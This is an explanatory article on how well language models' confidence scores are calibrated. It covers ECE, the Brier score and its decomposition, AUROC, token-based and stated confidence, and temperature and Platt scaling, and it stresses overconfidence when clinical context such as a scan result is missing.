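# How well language models' confidence is calibrated, and why it overstates what they know when context is missing

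## What calibration means and how it is scored

A language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It can also give a confidence with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. Calibration is how closely those numbers match how often the answers are correct. Weather forecasters have scored their probabilities since at least 1950, and one of the standard measures of calibration, the Brier score, comes from their field.

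Suppose a doctor pastes notes on a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen into a language model, and the notes don't include the scan that would settle the diagnosis. The model replies that the patient has appendicitis, with 95% confidence. The diagnosis may well be right, but the model would have given the same answer and the same confidence from those notes whatever the scan showed.

The Alvarado score, a checklist that gives points for eight findings in suspected appendicitis, is a much cruder tool than a language model but handles missing information better. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on ways of checking what language models produce, describes a program that computes the score for a fictional patient whose record lacks some of the findings. The result is a range from 3 to 8, which is too wide to support a diagnosis. A confidence figure of 95%, given alone, would not show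 that findings were missing. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) points out that patient histories are often incomplete, while most medical test sets for language models assume that the right answer is always among the options.

### Where the number comes from

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

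$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Suppose the doctor offers four diagnoses labelled A to D, and the logits of the four letters are 5, 1, 1 and 1. Softmax over those letters gives A a probability of about 0.948 and each of the others about 0.017. Tahermazandarani and colleagues compute one of their confidence scores in just this way. Only the differences between logits count, so adding 10 to all four would change nothing. The four probabilities also add up to 1 whatever the notes contain. An even spread across the letters can reflect doubt, but no share of the total stands for "the notes are too thin to tell" unless somebody adds that as a fifth option.

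Once it has these next-token probabilities, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability of that string of words, not the probability that the answer is true. A correct diagnosis can be phrased in many ways, each with a small probability, while a false one may be a stock phrase with a high probability. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) state in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that nothing the model produces while generating an answer gives the probability that the answer as a whole is correct.

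Researchers therefore have to construct a confidence score, either by computing it from the probabilities or logits of the output tokens (token confidence) or by having the model state it in the reply (verbalised confidence). The definitions below apply to both. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) observes that the standard measures need only two inputs for each answer, a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. Correctness is easy to judge for a multiple-choice question, harder for an essay, and harder still when the judgement is about whether any information is missing.

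A model's logits depend on both its context and its parametric knowledge. Context is everything the model is given to read before it answers, including the question, documents, images and earlier turns of the conversation. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can use without being shown it, and is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alves and Vermeersch use two question sets that rely on different sources. SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, while TruthfulQA supplies no passage, so the model has to choose among listed options using what it already learned. The appendicitis case requires both kinds of information. A model can learn in training what appendicitis usually looks like, but it can only get this patient's scan results from the context.

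Research on calibration often distinguishes base models from instruction-tuned models. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with good replies, and usually also on human judgements of which of two replies is better. The chatbots most people use are instruction-tuned. The extra training changes the logits, so a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it can choose the same answer but assign it different probabilities.

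### The definition, and expected calibration error

Let $C$ be the confidence attached to an answer. The scores are calibrated if, for every value $c$ that they take,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c$$

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. This match has to hold at every confidence level. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a model that gets seven out of ten predictions right at a confidence of 0.7, which is calibrated at that level but may still be miscalibrated at 0.9.

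Calibration is a property of a group of answers. If a patient is diagnosed with appendicitis at 95% confidence, the outcome of that one case can't show that 95% was the wrong figure. A long run of diagnoses made at 95% confidence can show it, if only 70% of them are correct. Overconfidence in this sense is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds the share of answers that are right.

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and with a finite number of answers most values turn up once or never. The usual way round this is to sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the mean gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

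$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Ten equal-width bins are a common choice.

A small example will serve for all the measures. A model answers twenty questions. Ten of the answers carry a confidence of 0.9 and ten carry 0.6, and six of each ten are right. In the 0.9 bin the gap is 0.3, in the 0.6 bin it is zero, and each bin holds half the answers, so

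$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.15$$

Mean confidence is 0.75 and the share of correct answers is 0.6, so overconfidence is 0.15, the same as the ECE. The two are equal here only because confidence is not below accuracy in either bin. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. To see the direction of the error, researchers draw a reliability diagram, which plots the share of correct answers in each bin against its confidence. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal and overconfident ones fall below it. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the example it is 0.3, twice the ECE.

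ECE depends on how answers are binned, which is a weakness. Suppose ten answers have a confidence of 0.9, ten have a confidence of 0.3, and six of each ten are right. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.3. With one bin for all twenty, the mean confidence and the share right are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. A single bin is an extreme case, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in any bin that is wide enough. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers seldom justify their choice of bins.

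### The Brier score and its three parts

Glenn Brier's score, from 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten answers at 0.9 therefore contribute 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, the ten at 0.6 contribute 2.40, and 5.70 divided by twenty is 0.285.

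Squaring may look arbitrary, but it has a useful consequence. Take a group of answers of which a share $a$ is right, all with the same confidence $c$. Their average score is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, so the score is lowest when $c = a$. Overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

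The same identity, applied group by group, leads to the split that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets it out for forecasts that take $K$ distinct values. Let $n_k$ be the number of answers with confidence $c_k$, $a_k$ the share of those that are right, and $\bar{a}$ the share right overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}$$

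$$\text{REL} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2, \qquad \text{RES} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2, \qquad \text{UNC} = \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

REL, for reliability, is the calibration error in squared form, so lower is better despite the name. RES, for resolution, measures how much the share of right answers differs between groups. It is subtracted so that confidence values that separate right answers from wrong ones improve the score. UNC, for uncertainty, depends only on the overall share of right answers, so changing the confidence values does not affect it.

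In the example, REL is ½ × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.045. Both groups are right 60% of the time, the same as the whole set, so RES is zero. UNC is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. REL − RES + UNC is 0.045 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.285, as before.

Siegert also shows a simpler way to read the terms. REL is how much the Brier score falls when each confidence is replaced by the share of answers that were right at that confidence. RES is how much lower this corrected score is than that of a forecast that always gives the overall share of right answers. In the example, the correction changes 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves 0.6 alone. Every answer then has a confidence of 0.6, the same as the constant forecast, so both have a Brier score of 0.24. RES is 0 because answers given at 0.9 were right no more often than those given at 0.6.

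If a researcher bins continuous confidences before computing the three terms, the terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because values within a bin vary. Brier scores are also hard to compare across sets of questions, because UNC differs between sets. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rainforest, where a forecaster who announces a 95% chance of rain every day will get a very good score. If it does rain on 95% of days, the score is 0.0475, even though the forecaster has shown no skill. It is therefore sensible to compare a Brier score with that of the constant forecast on the same data.

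### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC measures something that ECE leaves out. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that originally described how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a plainer reading: pick one diseased and one healthy patient at random, and the area is the probability that the diseased one received the higher rating of suspicion. For language models the pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one:

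$$\text{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Twelve of the twenty answers are right and eight are wrong, which makes 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 24 pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In another 24, the reverse is true. The remaining 48 are ties, and each counts as one half. The result is (24 + 48/2) / 96 = 0.5, so the scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without the half credit for ties, the result would be 0.25, and the scores would wrongly look worse than random.

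AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them changes calibration but leaves AUROC the same. Confidence scores can also be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures, so *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to give better confidence estimates, reports AUROC beside ECE and the Brier score.

### Calibrated is not the same as informative

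Now suppose the model gives all twenty answers a confidence of 0.6. Twelve are right, which is 60%, so the ECE is zero, and the Brier score falls from 0.285 to 0.24. Both scores improve, but because the confidence is the same for every question, it doesn't help identify the eight wrong answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a constant predictor of this kind to argue that calibration alone is an insufficient test.

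Suppose instead that the model's two confidence scores did carry information, and divided the same twelve right and eight wrong answers into one group of ten with nine right and another group of ten with three right.

| Confidence attached | Right in each group | ECE | REL | RES | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 6 of 10 and 6 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
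| 0.6 throughout | 12 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 9 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 and 0.75 | 9 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0.253 | 0.81 |

UNC is 0.24 in every row. The score in the bottom row is badly overconfident, with the highest ECE of the four and a worse Brier score than the constant 0.6. It is still far more useful than the constant because its errors can be corrected. Anyone with a record of past answers can learn that answers scored 0.95 are correct 90% of the time and those scored 0.75 are correct 30% of the time. Relabelling the scores with those values produces the row above. Relabelling can't help separate correct answers from wrong ones in the top row, where answers are correct 60% of the time at both values. In their guidance on checking weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that a statistical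 correction can, in principle, always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

But that repair works only if the past answers resemble the future ones. Matta and colleagues stress that a score is calibrated only with respect to a particular set of questions. Suppose the twenty answers include ten based on complete notes, of which nine were right, and ten based on notes that lacked something important, of which three were right. A constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is 0.3 too low on the complete notes and 0.3 too high on the incomplete ones. A model can therefore have a good average ECE and still be seriously overconfident when context is missing, and only a test that scores those cases separately will reveal it.

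### Why the difference matters in use

People build systems that act on confidence scores. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated health care, where a doctor should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. In software agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, confidence can determine whether the system acts, searches for more information, asks the user or stops. Alves and Vermeersch describe the simplest arrangement, a gate that lets the system act on answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. They would set the threshold high for an entry in a patient record, where a mistake is hard to reverse, and lower for the label on a support ticket.

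Suppose a doctor's review always finds the right answer and carries a loss of 1 unit, while acting on a wrong answer carries a loss of 5. Acting on an answer with probability $c$ of being right then has an average loss of $5(1-c)$, which is less than 1 when $c$ is above 0.8. The threshold for acting without a review is therefore 0.8.

With the original scores, the gate lets through the ten answers at 0.9. Four of them are wrong, which costs 20, and sending the other ten to the doctor costs 10. The total is 30, so overconfidence has made the gate worse than having the doctor review all twenty, which would cost 20. The constant score of 0.6 sends everything to the doctor and costs 20, which is safe but saves no work. The score that gives 0.9 and 0.3 lets through ten answers, one of them wrong, for a total of 15. Calibration makes 0.8 the right threshold, but the score also needs resolution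 for the gate to be better than reviewing everything.

A threshold does not determine what to do with an answer that falls below it. If confidence is 0.6 because the scan is missing, somebody needs to fetch the scan, but if it is 0.6 because the scan is hard to read, a radiologist needs to look at it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures treat different sources of uncertainty alike, though each needs its own response. They separate a lack of knowledge, which retrieval or more training could reduce, from ambiguity in the input, which they regard as irreducible and as a reason to abstain. They class underspecified context as irreducible. That is reasonable when nobody can clarify the question, but in the appendicitis case a phone call may be enough to get the scan result. To choose between fetching and abstaining, a system needs to estimate whether the context is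 sufficient for a correct answer, and confidence in the answer does not provide that estimate.

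## Confidence read from token probabilities

Early studies of calibration in language models took confidence scores directly from the probabilities of the words in the answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found them poorly calibrated. Researchers have since found several other ways to get a confidence score from the same model. These scores are easy to confuse because they all lie between 0 and 1, but most are probabilities of different events, and one or two are not probabilities.

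### The likelihood of a whole answer

The likelihood of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. It is the chance that the model would write exactly that string, so it shrinks as answers get longer. An answer of five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a likelihood of 0.59, and an answer of twenty such tokens has a likelihood of 0.12, although the model was equally confident in every token.

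The usual correction takes the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens:

$$p(y \mid x)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.9, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 whether the answer is short or long. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe this mean as a common way to compare outputs of different lengths. But it is not the probability of any event, and its values for competing answers don't add up to 1. It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens, nineteen with a probability of 0.99 and one, the name of the inflamed organ, with a probability of 0.2. The answer's likelihood is 0.17, but its geometric mean is 0.91, which is higher than if every token had a probability of 0.9.

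### One answer in several wordings

Correcting for length does nothing about synonyms. Suppose a doctor asks for a short diagnosis and the model has only four possible replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| appendicitis | 0.27 |
| acute appendicitis | 0.25 |
| an inflamed appendix | 0.18 |
| ovarian torsion | 0.30 |

Three of the replies give appendicitis in different words, and their probabilities add up to 0.70. None of the three is above 0.27, and the most likely single reply is ovarian torsion. If appendicitis is correct, the probability of each wording is low because the total is split among several wordings, so it is a poor measure of doubt about the diagnosis.

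Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when a test lists only one of them as an option. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss by subtracting the probability of each option's listed wording from the total probability of all its synonyms, then summing over the options. If a test lists "appendicitis" and "ovarian torsion", the loss in the example is 0.70 − 0.27 = 0.43. The paper also shows that the competition cannot change the chosen option if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options. Here the gap is only 0.03, and a test that picks the most probable listed string would record the wrong diagnosis.

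### Agreement among sampled answers

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning. Nobody can list every possible reply, but a sample is enough to estimate the total. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer, using a second model where simple text matching was not enough. The confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, which estimates the probability that one more reply from the same model would have that meaning. In the example, about 35 of 50 replies would name appendicitis, for a confidence of 0.7, with a sampling error of about 6 percentage points.

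Semantic entropy uses the same groups but measures how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_{m} p(m)\log p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of meaning $m$. It is zero when every reply means the same and grows as the replies scatter. With natural logarithms, the entropy of the four strings above is 1.37, while the entropy of the two diagnoses is 0.61, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty was about wording. Since entropy is not a probability, it can rank answers by AUROC, but nobody can compute its ECE without first converting it into one.

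The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples replies, groups those that imply each other, and sums the token-based probabilities of the replies in each group. Using each group's share of the samples instead avoids the need for the model's probabilities. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) notes that closed models do not always reveal these.

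Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Letting a model reason before it answered could also upset its calibration, sometimes by making it underconfident. When base models worked through school maths problems step by step, their most common answer was almost always right, although it made up well below 100% of the samples.

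Every sample starts from the same context, however, so if a patient's notes lack the scan, all 50 replies may still agree on appendicitis.

### Probabilities of option letters

Another way to avoid competing wordings is to list the possible answers and have the model reply with a letter, which is a single token. A softmax over the letters' logits gives the probability of each letter, given that the next token is one of them. This calculation ignores every other token the model might have produced.

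Models usually put very little probability on tokens other than the option letters. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, measured this share for four open-weight, instruction-tuned models, and it averaged at most 0.7% on every set of questions. But for seven questions whose options did not fit the case described, the most likely next token of Google's Gemma 4 31B was "NONE" or "None". A softmax over only the letters discards that reply and divides all the probability among options that don't fit.

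In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, built at the AI company Anthropic. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt labelled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, and was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full.

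The same researchers then replaced the last option of each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not help. Kadavath and colleagues point out that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires comparing the options. To use "none of the above" properly, a model has to judge separately whether each option is right, and good calibration on the ordinary format did not show that it could do this.

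### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a score for open questions, which have no options to list. In their first method, they have the model write an answer, then give it the question and that answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of the letter A, called P(True), is an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Because the verdict is a single token, the probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer.

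Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its sampled answers to the question before it judged one of them also helped, though less for computer code and long maths solutions. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in smaller models' output than in their own.

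P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is computed before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". P(IK) therefore predicts the share of sampled answers to a question that are correct. That share can be high even when the model lacks knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time if it picked numbers at random.

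On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.86. The ranking carried over to arithmetic, which the training had not covered, but the calibration did not. The AUROC on arithmetic was 0.93, but the Brier score was 0.194, and it fell to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, neither ranking nor calibration carried over well, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

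P(IK) rose when the prompt supplied relevant context, even though the training had used only bare questions. When asked only which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%. Across the trivia set, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones. On maths problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

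This is good evidence that the score responds to what is in the context, but weaker evidence that it can detect missing information. The trivia test compared a relevant article with no article at all, so it didn't show what happens when an article covers the right subject but omits the fact in question. P(IK) may also reflect mainly how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models on different text and looked at questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it could answer itself.

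### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

If a developer has a set of questions with known answers, two standard methods can correct an overconfident score without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher values make the probabilities more even. The logits 5, 1, 1 and 1 give the first option a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1, 0.71 at 2 and 0.39 at 6. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the usual fitting method, which chooses the temperature that minimises the average of $-\log p$ for the correct answers in the calibration set. The method needs little data because it fits only one number, but very small sets are risky. If the model happens to get every question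 in the set right, the fit pushes the temperature towards zero and the confidence towards 100%. One safeguard the paper suggests is to rule out temperatures below 1.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to a single score $z$ for each answer:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Guo and colleagues, who made temperature scaling popular for neural networks, present it as a one-parameter variant of the older Platt scaling. Platt scaling's extra parameter lets it make corrections that temperature scaling can't. In the previous section's example, an overconfident model's answers at 0.95 were right 90% of the time and those at 0.75 were right 30% of the time. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the confidence, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. Platt scaling replaces $z$ with $az + b$, and with $a = 1.65$ and $b = -2.66$ it turns 0.95 into 0.9 and 0.75 into 0.3. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature can't turn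 0.75 into 0.3, because it moves a confidence towards 0.5 or away from it but never across it.

Platt scaling gives answers with a higher $z$ a higher $q$ as long as $a$ is positive, so the answers keep their order and AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling divides all the logits of a question by the same positive number, so the options keep their order and the model's choice and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

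Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question, but when there are more than two options, it can change which questions have the more confident answers. Take one question with logits 10, 8.5, 0 and 0 and another with logits 3, 0, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top options have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.87. At a temperature of 5, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.38, so the first question now has the more confident answer. The first question has one close alternative and the second has three distant ones, which gain more probability in total when the temperature rises. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so applying a single temperature to all of them can change it. Using separate temperatures for different types of question can reorder answers further.

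### From GPT-4 to the open models of 2026

The best-known calibration curves for a language model appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI plotted the model's probabilities for the letters A to D on part of MMLU against how often each option was right, both for the base model and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. OpenAI calls the base model "highly calibrated" and says post-training hurt calibration significantly. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so accuracy did not explain the change. The curves use the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. Kadavath and colleagues drew their charts the same way but computed ECE from the chosen option alone, which they note gives a larger error.

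Their own quick test of a chatbot version had already found the same problem, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the model's calibration on three sets of questions. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, like GPT-4, was well calibrated on MMLU as a base model but clearly overconfident in its post-trained versions.

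There is little more to report on the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figures for 2026 come mostly from open models, whose logits anyone can read. Many are by-products of competing efforts to build "decision models", which return a probability for each listed option without writing any text. Jev, a commercial product, started the trend, and several groups then asked whether ordinary chatbots could do the same job.

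Published results on calibration look contradictory. Geuter and colleagues found that the raw letter probabilities of the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B were far too extreme. The best-fitting temperature was 5.96 for multiple-choice questions and 7.24 for yes/no questions. At the yes/no temperature, a raw confidence of 99% becomes about 65%. On hard multiple-choice questions, the calibration scores they report correspond to an ECE of about 0.21 before temperature scaling and 0.08 after it. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) measured an ECE of 0.057 for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, without any correction. They numbered the options instead of using letters, but a letter-based reading of the same model had a similar ECE of 0.061.

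The contrast partly reflects a real difference between the models. Geuter and colleagues tested both with the same method, and Qwen3.5-4B needed temperatures of only 1.38 and 1.31, compared with 5.96 and 7.24 for Gemma. Gemma was more accurate, so a more accurate model does not always have more trustworthy raw confidence. But Qwen3.5-4B's ECE of 0.057 comes from just 231 questions. On six other datasets, Geuter and colleagues found a raw ECE of 0.109 for the same model, almost twice as high. The low error also does not extend to the whole Qwen family, since Li and Wagle measured 0.278 for the older and smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

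Comparing these models with their base versions complicates the lesson of GPT-4. Geuter and colleagues gave both versions the same plain prompt, without chat formatting, and subtracted accuracy from mean confidence:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.6 points | +14.7 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | +1.3 points | +23.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.2 points | +0.8 points |

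The Gemma models follow the usual pattern of becoming overconfident after instruction tuning, but in Qwen3.5-4B the base version is the overconfident one. This exception calls for some caution because, with the plain prompt, only 30% of the tuned Qwen model's next-token probability fell on the option letters, compared with 99.9% in its normal chat format. The small gap between its confidence and accuracy therefore reflects only that 30%. Still, the exception is enough to show that overconfidence doesn't always follow tuning.

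A fitted temperature also corrects confidence only on average. Gemma 4 31B answered all 160 questions about negation correctly and, before the correction, scored a perfect 100 on them for accuracy and calibration combined. The temperatures that helped it elsewhere made it underconfident on these questions and lowered the score to 94.3. On 35 questions for which the exact probability of each answer was known, the combined score fell from 76.3 to 52.5.

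## Confidence that the model states

Temperature scaling needs a model's logits, which the companies that sell the leading models often keep private. Anyone can still ask such a model how sure it is of an answer, and the figure it gives is its verbalised confidence. If a model replies with a diagnosis and "90%", its verbalised confidence is 0.9, even if the token "90" had a probability of only 0.6.

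### Ways of asking

The prompts below, some shortened, come from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* by Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) and *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025).

| What the model gives | Prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A number with the answer | "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." | Xiong and colleagues |
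| A number in a second turn | "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." | Tian and colleagues |
| Several candidate answers | "Provide your K best guesses and the probability that each is correct" | Xiong and colleagues |
| Words | "describe how likely it is that your guess is correct", with a list of phrases | Tian and colleagues |
| A rating before any answer | "Read the questions and estimate how many you can answer correctly" | Xu and colleagues |

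When the model rates its answer in a second turn, the answer is already fixed. The rating can follow in the same conversation or in a new conversation, where the prompt presents the answer as a possible one and asks how likely it is to be correct. This method is close to P(True), but the score is the number the model writes rather than the probability of a token.

The idea of asking a model for several guesses comes from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives to their first answer. Tian and colleagues take the guess with the highest stated probability as the model's answer.

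To score confidence that a model states in words, researchers must first convert the words into numbers. Tian and colleagues let the model choose from phrases that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted them in two ways. The first used probabilities that 123 people gave the phrases in a survey. The second gave each phrase the model's accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase.

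A model that rates its confidence before answering is estimating its chance of success rather than judging a particular answer. Xu and colleagues showed models ten questions, asked how many they could answer correctly, and had them answer in a separate prompt. A reply of 7 amounts to a confidence of 0.7 for the group, but it does not show which three answers are likely to be wrong. As a control, models answered the questions and estimated their score in the same reply. Asking first lowers confidence, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. On expert-level physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32, 0.31 and 0.21 in the control to 0.21, 0.16 and 0.10 with the separate estimate. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B answered about 90% correctly, its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

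Small changes to the request also change the confidence a model states. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for a confidence rating in three equivalent wordings. Changing the wording shifted the rating by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. Xu and colleagues found that models stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman than when told to answer as an expert, although their accuracy was similar.

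A model's stated confidence can also differ between words and numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that one model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain scenarios when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it rated itself on a numerical scale. Tian and colleagues found that numbers worked about as well as words or better, so neither format is safer for every model. A calibration result therefore applies to a particular model and prompt.

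### The first studies

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, reported the first model trained to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They collected answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. For training, they labeled each answer with the percentage of problems of the same type that GPT-3 got right. If it solved 30% of one type, they labeled every answer of that type 30%, including the correct ones. The model learned to state its confidence after each answer, either as a percentage or as one of five words.

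They then tested the model on different kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than the constant, scoring 0.155 against 0.153. Two confidence measures based on token probabilities did worse than stated confidence on the questions with several answers and better on multiplication and division. The model was underconfident on the questions with several answers. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on those questions and 21% on the training problems, and its stated confidence did not rise enough to match.

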